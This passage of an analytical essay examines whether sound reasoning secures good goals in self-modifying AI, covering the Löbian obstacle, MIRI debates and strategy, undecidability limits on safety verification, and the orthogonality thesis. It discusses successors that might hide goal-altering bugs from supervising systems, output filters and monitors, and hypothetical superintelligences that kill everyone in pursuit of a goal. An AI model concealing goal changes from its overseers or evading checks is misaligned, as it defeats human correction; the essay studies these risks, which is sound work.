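Steinhardt argued that a self-modifying program can choose modifications that are easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every transition between groups that might occur, and check this simplified model completely. Or it could require every modification to come with a proof of safety. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from that requirement. The builders trust the first system because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe, but Löb's theorem stops the first system from trusting its successor for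 the same reason.

Steinhardt also pointed out that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein agreed, but doubted that ordinary reasoning was reliable enough, and gave the example of a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected it either to fail, perhaps by losing its values, or to stop well short of a billion changes because it could not be confident enough in each one. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get that confidence. Steinhardt didn't think this example captured their disagreement. They agreed that the main question was whether some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to formal logic, escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt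 thought this likely, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely.

Christiano thinks that talk of "billions" of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13. By then the system is so much better at AI design that it has made its builders' original work obsolete. He adds that bugs are not catastrophic before AI does most of the design work, so at most tens of changes matter. Developers can also save up small changes and deploy them together. Waiting for a 30% gain before each release would slow them by less than 25%.

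If failures are independent, keeping the total risk over a billion changes to 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per change. For ten changes, one in a thousand is enough. Ordinary testing might conceivably support a rate of one in a thousand, but not one in 100 billion.

However, the number of changes doesn't determine how risky each one is. If every 30% improvement means training a new neural network, each one may alter the goal. If the risk is 10% per change, the chance of at least one failure in ten changes is about 65%. The problem also remains after ten improvements have made the parent obsolete, because the new system has to approve successors of its own. People can leave that to it only if its goal survived all ten changes.

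Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky discussed testing with MIRI in October 2013. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky accepts statistical guarantees, but only for what they cover. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel have gone well, he trusts the next draw from the same barrel. He argues that this kind of guarantee doesn't cover a system that becomes superintelligent, because the system will change parameters that it had no chance to change during testing.

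Steinhardt doubted that a system would make good decisions 10,000 times and then suddenly make a terrible one. He argued that the brain is robust because hardly any of its decisions come from a single place. Yudkowsky answered that people cannot edit their own code. The two sides disagreed less about methods. Luke Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, compared the task with sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected to relying entirely on theorem proving, and Muehlhauser said that even the Mars rover's builders didn't do that.

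### Bugs that change the goal

Even if only tens of changes matter, a bad one could be fatal if nobody notices it. Christiano is most concerned about errors that stay hidden, presumably because the new system has a motive to hide them. Such a bug has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises. He thinks programmers can probably avoid this specific kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general. Earlier versions can watch their successors, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervisory systems fail at once. Software is most fragile when an attacker searches for improbable flaws, and he says AI design generally has no attacker.

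In the register example, an observer who knows what the owner wants would notice the typing error as soon as the successor wrote 3 and 5, which supports Christiano's view. But a checker that compared the result with the same miswritten G would approve it. The safeguard works only if some supervisor has the right goal, and Christiano assumes in his scenario that the parent has it.

Christiano acknowledges that a small error could turn a friendly design into an unfriendly one, but replies that people can choose designs that don't have this weakness. It is less clear that they can do so with neural networks. A network has no line of code that specifies its goal, so training might change the goal without anyone making a programming error. Whether people would notice such a change is an empirical question, and experiments with deliberately hidden objectives are better evidence than either side's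 intuitions.

Yudkowsky was worried about the same kind of error. In the MIRI transcript he accepts a visual system trained by statistical learning if people understand the learning algorithm and it only forms beliefs. He also doesn't care what produces a proof, as long as the proof is valid and its source can't break out and attack the rest of the system. He wants more rigour in the parts that set policy and control self-modification, because an error there can "twist the future purpose of the system". So even the tiling work's main author was stricter about mistakes that would damage the goal than about those that would produce a false belief.

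### Whether successors inherit gaps in reasoning

Christiano himself raises the objection that delegation would fail if the first system could not recognise what its own reasoning lacked. When people design an AI, they decide, at least implicitly, which patterns of reasoning it counts as valid. If they leave out a pattern that humans accept, the system will treat it as an error and build successors that reject it too, so the gap could become permanent. The case for working on reasoning first needs something like this claim, because otherwise a capable successor could fill the gap later.

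He replies that any effective reasoner that wants to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. It can accept the laws of arithmetic provisionally, as it would accept laws of nature. People seem to have acquired their logic in a similar way. They have argued about rules of reasoning and revised them, and their brains came from natural selection, which does not reason logically.

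The reply is convincing for reasoning errors that lead to failed predictions, but some errors never do. An agent that reasons in PA*, the consistent but unsound system described above, expects a search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 to stop eventually. No observation can refute this, because the search could always stop later. An agent that weighed evidence might still come to doubt it as the years passed, but one that treated its axioms as certain would not.

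In a second example, about decision-making, Soares and Fallenstein describe a deterministic agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats its copy's action as fixed and defects, and so does the copy. The agent may predict this outcome perfectly, but on their view it is wrong about what would have happened if it had cooperated, which it never observes. It can also keep its method and explain why pairs of cooperators earn more by saying that each was lucky to face a cooperator. Soares and Fallenstein think that such reasoning may be good enough to build smarter-than-human systems, which could then act badly even if their goals were right.

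Some gaps in reasoning could persist, though probably fewer than the objection suggests, and a wrong goal is more likely to persist. An agent has a motive to improve unsound reasoning because it often gets in the way of what the agent wants. But the agent has no such motive to correct a wrong goal, since that goal is what it wants, and accurate predictions only help the agent achieve it. This is a strong reason to rank getting the goal right above getting the reasoning right, even for someone who rejects Christiano's optimism about subtle bugs.

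### Four arguments for highly reliable agent designs

MIRI called the wider programme "highly reliable agent designs". It included work on the Löbian obstacle, decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments for the programme that supporters and critics had often treated as one.

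| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, for example of how flawed decision procedures fail | It may also speed up AI capabilities |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research may clarify them too, and a loose theory may not help with real systems |
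| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI system will behave | The same as for precise specification |

The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to put this research ahead of other safety work. The researcher Wei Dai, who applied it to decision theory, still stopped working on the subject because he feared his work would advance AI capabilities.

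Precise specification requires a theory of only one system that people can build and understand, while prediction requires a theory that covers every system, including those built by methods people don't understand. Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy doubted that exact theories would be used in practice, noting that existing mathematical accounts of ideal agents and ideal prediction did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. His objection is especially serious for precise specification, because a blueprint for a safe agent helps only if someone builds from it. To help with the neural networks that laboratories build, the programme would have to clarify concepts or aid prediction. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the programme on the basis of prediction, although another researcher, John Wentworth, had.

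None of the four arguments depends on sound reasoning being more important than good goals. In a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Soares hopes that a basic understanding of reasoning will help people deal with deception and unstable goals. Defenders of the programme wanted to understand how reasoning and goals work together in an agent, so showing that the goal claim matters more would not refute them. But it would count against the view that solving the Löbian obstacle gives them most of what they need.

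### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI later gave up most of this work. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. By December 2020 Soares had judged that this second effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team, whose members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

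MIRI (2024) wrote in December that it changed course because alignment research, at MIRI and in the wider field, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It didn't say that the Löbian obstacle had turned out to be unimportant or that the researchers should have worked on goals instead, and it was also pessimistic about research on goals. The change of course is therefore evidence that the problems were hard to solve quickly, but it is little evidence about which of them matters most.

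One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent from the new priorities in the strategy update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce frameworks for safety standards. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's former communications manager, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI never stopped alignment research, though it is now a much smaller part of what MIRI does. She adds that a technical solution will still be necessary because MIRI doesn't want to halt AI research forever.

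Yudkowsky and Soares have come to favour a kind of delegation themselves. According to the MIRI update, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Like Christiano, they would hand the problem to more capable reasoners, but theirs would start out with human values.

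## Whether incompleteness and undecidability also limit proofs about goals

Löb's theorem stops a parent from proving that a successor with the same logic reasons soundly. This would matter less if the parent could still prove whatever it needed about the successor's goal. But "the successor has the right goal" can mean three things:

- The successor's code contains the objective G.
- Its behaviour always satisfies a formal specification, S.
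- S captures what people want.

### Finding the objective in the code

In the register example, anyone can read the successor's program to see whether it specifies a product of 12 or 15. No incompleteness theorem prevents this, because the question is about the program's text.

The answer doesn't establish much, because the successor with the shortcut also contains the correct G and can still write 4 and 4. A line of code matters only if the program reaches it and acts on it, and whether it does is a question about behaviour.

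Inspection reveals even less about a neural network's goal. The training code specifies an objective, but nobody can identify which weights encode the trained network's goal.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties that depend only on a program's output for each input, such as never printing the letter X. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Logicians call such a question *undecidable*.

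The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of its output.

Now suppose a safety checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing, such as writing 4 and 4 in the registers. Take any program P and any input x, and build a new program that does this:

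1. Run P on x in isolation, so that P can't touch the registers.
2. Write 4 and 4.

The new program writes the forbidden numbers only if P halts on x, so it is safe exactly when P never halts on x. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for P and x by deciding whether the new program is safe. No algorithm can do that for every P and x, so no such checker exists.

Incompleteness also affects proofs about single programs. Suppose a program searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and writes 4 and 4 if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never writes 4 and 4, but by Gödel's second theorem, PA can't prove that it never does. A stronger logic such as T₁ can prove it, but can't prove the same about a program that searches for a T₁ proof of 0 = 1.

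The theorems therefore limit the pursuit claim as well as the reasoning claim. If the forbidden step is to act without having concluded that the action serves G, the construction from the halting problem shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever take that step.

### Choosing a program with a proof in mind

Nobody would build any of these awkward programs as a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff already replied in the tiling paper that a theorem about arbitrary programs doesn't stop designers from choosing ones they can verify.

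Suppose the designers of the register system add a filter. The successor may search for numbers by any method, but only the filter can write to the registers. The filter computes the sum and product of each pair the search produces, and writes the pair only if the sum is 8 and the product is 12. PA can prove that this program never writes a wrong pair. The proof doesn't depend on how the search works, so the search could be a neural network that nobody understands.

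*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, concludes more broadly from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. This is right in the sense that a system that can run any program a user gives it can run P on x, so no method can predict its response to every request. But people can still prove some things about such a system, because the filter works however expressive the search behind it is.

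The reply works only if the successor's structure makes S provable, every action passes through the verified part, and later modifications leave that part intact. The filter also has to be able to check S when the successor acts. It can check a product by multiplying, but it has no such test for "this strategy will win the war". If it accepts that claim because the successor has proved it, the parent needs to know that what the successor proves is true. The reply then depends on the soundness premise again and faces the Löbian obstacle.

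Choosing a convenient design answers the objection from Rice's theorem but not the one from Löb's theorem. The successor in the tiling model already has such a design, clear enough for the parent to prove the acting rule, but the parent still gets stuck.

### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) applied Rice's theorem to AI in the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, later revised and published in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that someone has already written a computable *judge*, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They prove, directly from Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can tell, for every AI system, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. They stress that this result holds for *arbitrary*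 systems, and they recommend restricting designs by building AI from parts and operations with proven properties.

One of their designs is a filter much like the one above. The judge examines each output, and if it rejects one, the filter substitutes a dummy output that the judge accepts. This guarantees only that every output satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could make a system provably misaligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

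The title of the published version overstates what halting achieves. For example, a program could take a number n, run P on x for n steps, and write 4 and 4 if P has halted by then and nothing otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them exactly when P never halts on x, so a guarantee of halting doesn't make safety decidable. A fixed limit on the size of the input or the number of steps does make it decidable, because only finitely many cases then need checking. The argument works for the networks that Melo and colleagues use as their example because those networks have inputs of fixed size.

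An AI agent may have no such limit, because it calls a network repeatedly and feeds the results back in. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring the limit with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a utility function with a growing penalty for continued operation, which eventually outweighs any reward. The penalty is guaranteed to stop the system only if the system maximises that function, and someone would first have to show that a trained network does so.

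A single pass through a trained network is a fixed amount of arithmetic on a limited input, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking it. But checking usually takes too much computation, since an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, argues that tolerating a small error rate doesn't remove such complexity barriers. Training also selects weights for performance, not for whether anyone can prove things about them. Most networks therefore don't meet the conditions of the reply on their own.

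A filter around a network gives developers a proof only if the filter applies an exact test. Melo and colleagues compare their design with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained filters that block harmful outputs from language models, and note that such learned methods lack provable guarantees. A classifier that learned what "harmful" means from examples is itself a network that developers would have to certify.

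### Systems that rewrite themselves

A successor that modifies itself could pass a check today and fail it after its next change. In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety.

The main theorem on self-modification concerns a rule that turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. In his example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a new version that answers only the input 0. Whether a program keeps its status under such a rule is a non-trivial property of its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

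The proof also assumes that if two programs behave the same way, their next versions will too, even if their code differs. A system that edits its own source code might not meet this condition, because it might find an improvement in one program and miss it in another that behaves the same way.

Even if both assumptions hold, the conclusion about narrow AI doesn't follow. Suppose a successor solves many register puzzles, each with its own sum and product, under a rule that lets it rewrite its search but never its filter. Each version may solve puzzles that the last one couldn't, so its behaviour keeps changing, but a single proof about the filter covers every version. The rule never makes a safe program of this design unsafe, so an algorithm doesn't need to examine each change. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem doesn't apply if designers restrict self-modification to a small, fixed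 set of changes, which leaves the system less able to improve itself. A system restricted in this way isn't necessarily narrow.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects to the approach of Melo and colleagues because a self-modifying system may move to another machine. Designers can in principle check one finite machine exhaustively, but no algorithm can decide which statements hold for all finite machines. This is a good reason not to reuse a certificate on different hardware, but it too limits only methods that must handle every statement. Designers can still prove a particular statement about machines of any size, as they can with the filter.

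Another result is that a tower of AI supervisors, each checking the one below, always ends with a supervisor that nobody has certified. This assumes that every supervisor is a general AI that modifies itself. But a program that checks proofs can be short and fixed, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. A parent could therefore require a proof from a much more capable successor, and people could certify the checker themselves. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and notes that the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Someone also has to vouch for the axioms the checker uses.

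The other result is that a verifier which checks a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs will pass some system that misbehaves on the rest. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita wrongly extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, but a verifier can read the code as well as run it. Someone who sees from the code that a program ignores its input and always writes 2 and 6 knows what it will do on infinitely many inputs.

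### Certifying a single output

Hasan (2026) argues in an April preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, that a fixed verifier will fail to certify even some individual outputs that comply with a policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy as one string, x. The theorem is that a sound formal system of the usual kind can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity above n" once n is large enough.

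Suppose the system proved such a statement for some very large n. A short program could search through the system's proofs, stop at the first statement of this form, and print the x it names. The program needs to contain only the system's rules and the number n, which together take far fewer than n bits. So x has complexity below n, and the system has proved something false, which a sound system can't do.

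This argument doesn't depend on the part about compliance. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system can't prove "x has complexity above n" once n is large enough. If the system can't prove that statement, it can't prove the statement combined with another claim either. The theorem also holds for "x is a string, and x has complexity above n", but that doesn't mean a formal system can't recognise strings.

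Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. Suppose the policy forbids answers longer than ten words, the input is the record of a million coin tosses, and the AI answers "yes". The verifier may be unable to prove that this case is complex, but it can easily prove that the answer is short enough. If a program can check whether any given output complies, a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every true case of compliance by reproducing the program's steps. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would be impossible if compliance were unprovable.

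### Whether a specification captures what people want

"S captures what people want" isn't a mathematical statement, so no incompleteness theorem applies to it and no proof can settle it. Someone could try to prove that S agrees with a formal model of people's preferences. That would be a mathematical question, and incompleteness might affect it. But deciding whether the model describes people correctly would still take evidence about people and judgement about whose wishes count.

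*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper released as a preprint, divides the difficulty of alignment into three parts. First, people must decide what the target should be, although they disagree and their values conflict. Second, they must find out what humans actually want and what an action will lead to. Third, the target can change, partly because AI systems influence the people whose values define it.

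Großmann cites work that uses theorems about voting and collective choice to argue that no single objective for an AI can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Those theorems are about conflicts between requirements, not what a formal system can prove about itself, so a stronger logic wouldn't help. One reply, which Großmann finds more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, though people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

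Großmann also argues that people should set the target before they see the results. Otherwise they can call any bad outcome unintended after the fact, which makes alignment untestable. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000. By the standards and knowledge of that year, the invention might have looked like exactly what its users wanted, even if transformers later did great harm. A proof that the system satisfied S in 2000 would still be valid, but it wouldn't show that S was wise.

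The title's claim that alignment isn't solvable rests mainly on other researchers' results and on the limits of monitoring and training. Großmann calls the computational results worst-case and says they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His case against general guarantees in open-ended use is more modest and more convincing than the title's claim.

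The claim that alignment isn't sufficient doesn't depend on undecidability. Großmann argues that systems which each meet their target can still do harm together. A thousand trading programs might each obey a strict limit on how much they sell, and still crash a market by selling on the same morning. A parent could have proved that each program satisfied S, but S only covered that program's own sales, and people also wanted a working market.

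## Whether sound reasoning leads an agent to good goals

No proof can settle whether a specification captures what people want. That would matter less if an agent that reasoned well enough came to want the right things by itself, because a parent AI could then prove that its successor reasons well enough and expect good goals to follow. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption, that AI systems become more moral as they become more intelligent.

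Long before AI, philosophers disagreed about whether reason leads to good goals. David Hume thought that belief alone, even a belief about what is good, never moves anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings see more clearly what is moral and are better motivated to do it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers analyzes machines that design ever more intelligent machines. He writes that if Kant was right, people would have less control over the values of a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, but its values should improve as it became more rational.

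### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an AI's intelligence and goals are independent: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He claims that, with a few exceptions, an agent with any amount of this skill could have any final goal, such as counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

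The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves. The agent could still have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it could be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. He doesn't make the much stronger claim that agents with bad goals are as easy to build as agents with good ones, or that every goal is equally easy to instil. He expects simple goals to be easier to give an AI than human-like values, and notes that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

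The claim about possibility is enough to show that soundness does not guarantee alignment. If even one possible agent reasons soundly and has a bad goal, then proving that a successor reasons soundly does not prove that its goal is good. The successor that writes 3 and 5 in the register example is such an agent.

How much the gap between sound reasoning and good goals matters in practice depends on which kinds of successor are easy to build. Suppose half of the successors a laboratory might train have good goals, but 90% of those that reason soundly do. A proof of sound reasoning would then raise the chance of good goals from 50% to 90%. That would be valuable evidence, though one in ten successors with such a proof would still have bad goals.

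### Armstrong's constructive argument

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that agents far more capable than the register program could also have bad goals. This matters because a critic could say that the program is too simple to be a guide, since it can't reflect on anything. Armstrong tries to make his argument without a theory of ethics. He sets aside moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, because philosophers disagree about it and no experiment can currently settle it. He mainly asks which motivations someone could put into a machine. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether a much smarter bomb would behave differently.

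Armstrong considers the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent, and an agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is of manageable size and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

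His argument begins with AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but would need an impossible amount of computation. Suppose someone rewards an agent like AIXI for achieving a goal, G, and asks it to design a second agent that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If the design succeeds in the thought experiment, an agent with goal G is possible, even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to say that the best conceivable designer would fail, and that a human society that spent a million years and huge resources on the task would fail too.

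Armstrong's argument about agents that people could build uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If the oracle is connected to an AI of human ability that has goal G, the AI can ask which of its available actions would best achieve G, and then take that action. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who thinks that superintelligence requires good goals has to say that nobody can build an oracle. But any superintelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it would be strange if that skill worked only for certain goals.

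Weaver's simpler arrangement, in which one agent only proves theorems and another does all the acting, has the same structure. The prover stays sound whichever question the acting agent asks. Its theorems about pairs of numbers whose product is 15 are as true as its theorems about pairs whose product is 12.

The oracle argument is weaker if an oracle needs goals of its own to be so capable, because it might then refuse to help or give misleading answers. Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. They are strongest against the claim that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, which would have to happen even if the builders foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it.

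### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. They reject it for *general intelligence*, which includes the human ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child can decide that crushing the opponent isn't the point. They then imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. They argue that if it can consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, it should also be able to consider that some things are more important than winning, and they see no principled reason why it could do only the first.

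Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe it. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing all humans "has negative utility, everything else being equal". If utility means games won, that claim is false, and a good reasoner will reject it.

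Häggström anticipates the objection that he has defined "utility" by the program's own goal, so he considers readings that don't depend on that goal. On one such reading, killing everyone would lower utility because it would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program can recognize that this is true, but it still needs a reason to care. Its only standard for judging whether another goal would be better is the goal it already has.

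People do revise their goals, which seems to count against the claim that an agent will keep its final goals. Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that final goals in humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Häggström thinks that people try out different goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are. His reply to Müller and Cannon is convincing for an agent with one explicit final goal. It is weaker for a successor whose goals are as vague and conflicting as a person's, because that successor would still have to work out what its final goals are.

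### Moral truth and motivation

On the Kantian view, a fully rational agent would see what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. According to Häggström, this would be true of a superintelligence only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. The third condition assumes *moral internalism*, the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't give this a probability of zero. He admits that his own argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be impossible if all three held.

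In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the overlap is probably smaller.

Dung grants a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it, but argues that it offers no protection. A professor might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and feel no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, a superintelligence could state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only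 that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement.

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more empirical argument. According to Dung, he cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and suggests that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of a situation together. If AI systems learn in the same way, developers may be unable to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability. Dung replies that skill in moral reasoning need not bring any motivation to act on it. Skill without motivation does seem possible, but Railton's suggestion is about what usually happens, so sound reasoning could still be some evidence of good goals. Dung thinks current training methods count against Railton's suggestion, since developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system that has to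 master the full range of real-world tasks.

Reflection might also lead an agent to one of several stable goals, depending on the goals it started with. Häggström, who credits Armstrong with this idea, notes that builders would then have to start the agent with goals close enough to a good stable goal.

Even if the Kantian view is right, it doesn't establish the goal claim, because people might not want what morality requires. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that learned this and acted on it would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so it would kill everyone.

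### Soundness and practical rationality

Soundness restricts what a system may conclude but doesn't require it to reach any particular conclusion, so a system that proves nothing is sound. Even if moral truths exist, a sound successor may never derive one. The logic of the tiling model doesn't need a word for "ought". If the successor did derive a moral truth, its acting rule would still refer only to G.

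A parent that proved the pursuit claim would also have proved that the rescue Kantians hope for can't happen. Suppose the successor with the miswritten 15 sees that it ought to write 2 and 6, and is moved to do so. The owner gains $20, but the successor has acted without concluding that its action serves G, so the pursuit claim is false.

Both sides are mostly arguing about *practical rationality*, which covers what an agent wants and does as well as what it believes. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, although the man has no false beliefs. Proving that all his conclusions were true would not reveal anything wrong with him. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but says he could still be excellent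 at finding means to his ends.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that an agent indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could reason soundly. In Sharon Street's version of the case, Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will want to cancel, so she has to force her future self to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her there. Bostrom himself thinks that a competent planner protects its present goals from later changes, but Hortense's goals change every week when Tuesday begins and again when it ends.

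Petersen thinks that practical reasoning aims at *coherence*, a mutual fit between beliefs and goals, and that this gives ethics some role in it. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program in full, because the builders would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody is left to use. So a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is. But if it corrects a goal by some standard, that standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. In 2016 he answered that coherence can guide the choice without being a goal itself, but in *Machines learning values* (2020) he still treats the dilemma as a problem for teaching values to machines.

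Christine Korsgaard, who works in Kant's tradition, goes further and argues that coherent agency is enough to make an agent ethical. Allan Gibbard's counterexample is a coherent Caligula who consistently seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that Korsgaard's view is highly controversial, and relies on further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have. Coherent goals can still be bad, roughly as consistent beliefs can still be false. PA*, for example, contains no contradiction, but one of its axioms is false. Similarly, a successor that aims for a product of 15 every day of the week has no conflicting goals but still costs the owner $1,000.

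| Standard | What it requires | An agent that meets it and has a bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | everything the agent proves is true | the successor that writes 3 and 5 |
| Instrumental rationality | the agent finds effective means to its goals | a paperclip maximiser |
| Coherence | its beliefs and goals fit together, including over time | Gibbard's Caligula |
| Kantian rationality | it sees what it ought to do and is moved by it | none, if the Kantian view is right |

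Only Kantian rationality rules out a morally bad goal, but it doesn't give the parent a shortcut. To certify that a successor is rational in this sense, the parent would have to show what motivates the successor to act, and a proof that its conclusions are true doesn't show that.

### When a better world model loses the goal

Reasoning can affect a goal even if there are no moral truths. A goal refers to things in the agent's model of the world, and a better model may not contain them. Soares and Fallenstein imagine rating a system by how much diamond there is after it has acted, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. This works while the system's model of physics contains atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model, the new model may have nothing labeled "atom", and someone has to specify which of its patterns correspond to the atoms in the old definition.

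Soares and Fallenstein call this problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. They cite Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper on such "ontological crises" as further reason to think that agents need an explicit mechanism for carrying a goal over to a new model.

Sound reasoning doesn't supply the mechanism. Suppose the successor in the register example learns that the computer stores each register in three copies and uses the value that most of them hold. G refers to "the number in the first register". That was clear in the successor's earlier, cruder model, where each register held one number, but the copies may disagree. The successor can prove true statements about each copy and about the majority, but none of them settles which number G refers to. If it decides that only the first copy matters, it may leave 2 and 6 in the first copies while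 the majority values are 3 and 5, and the owner loses $1,000.

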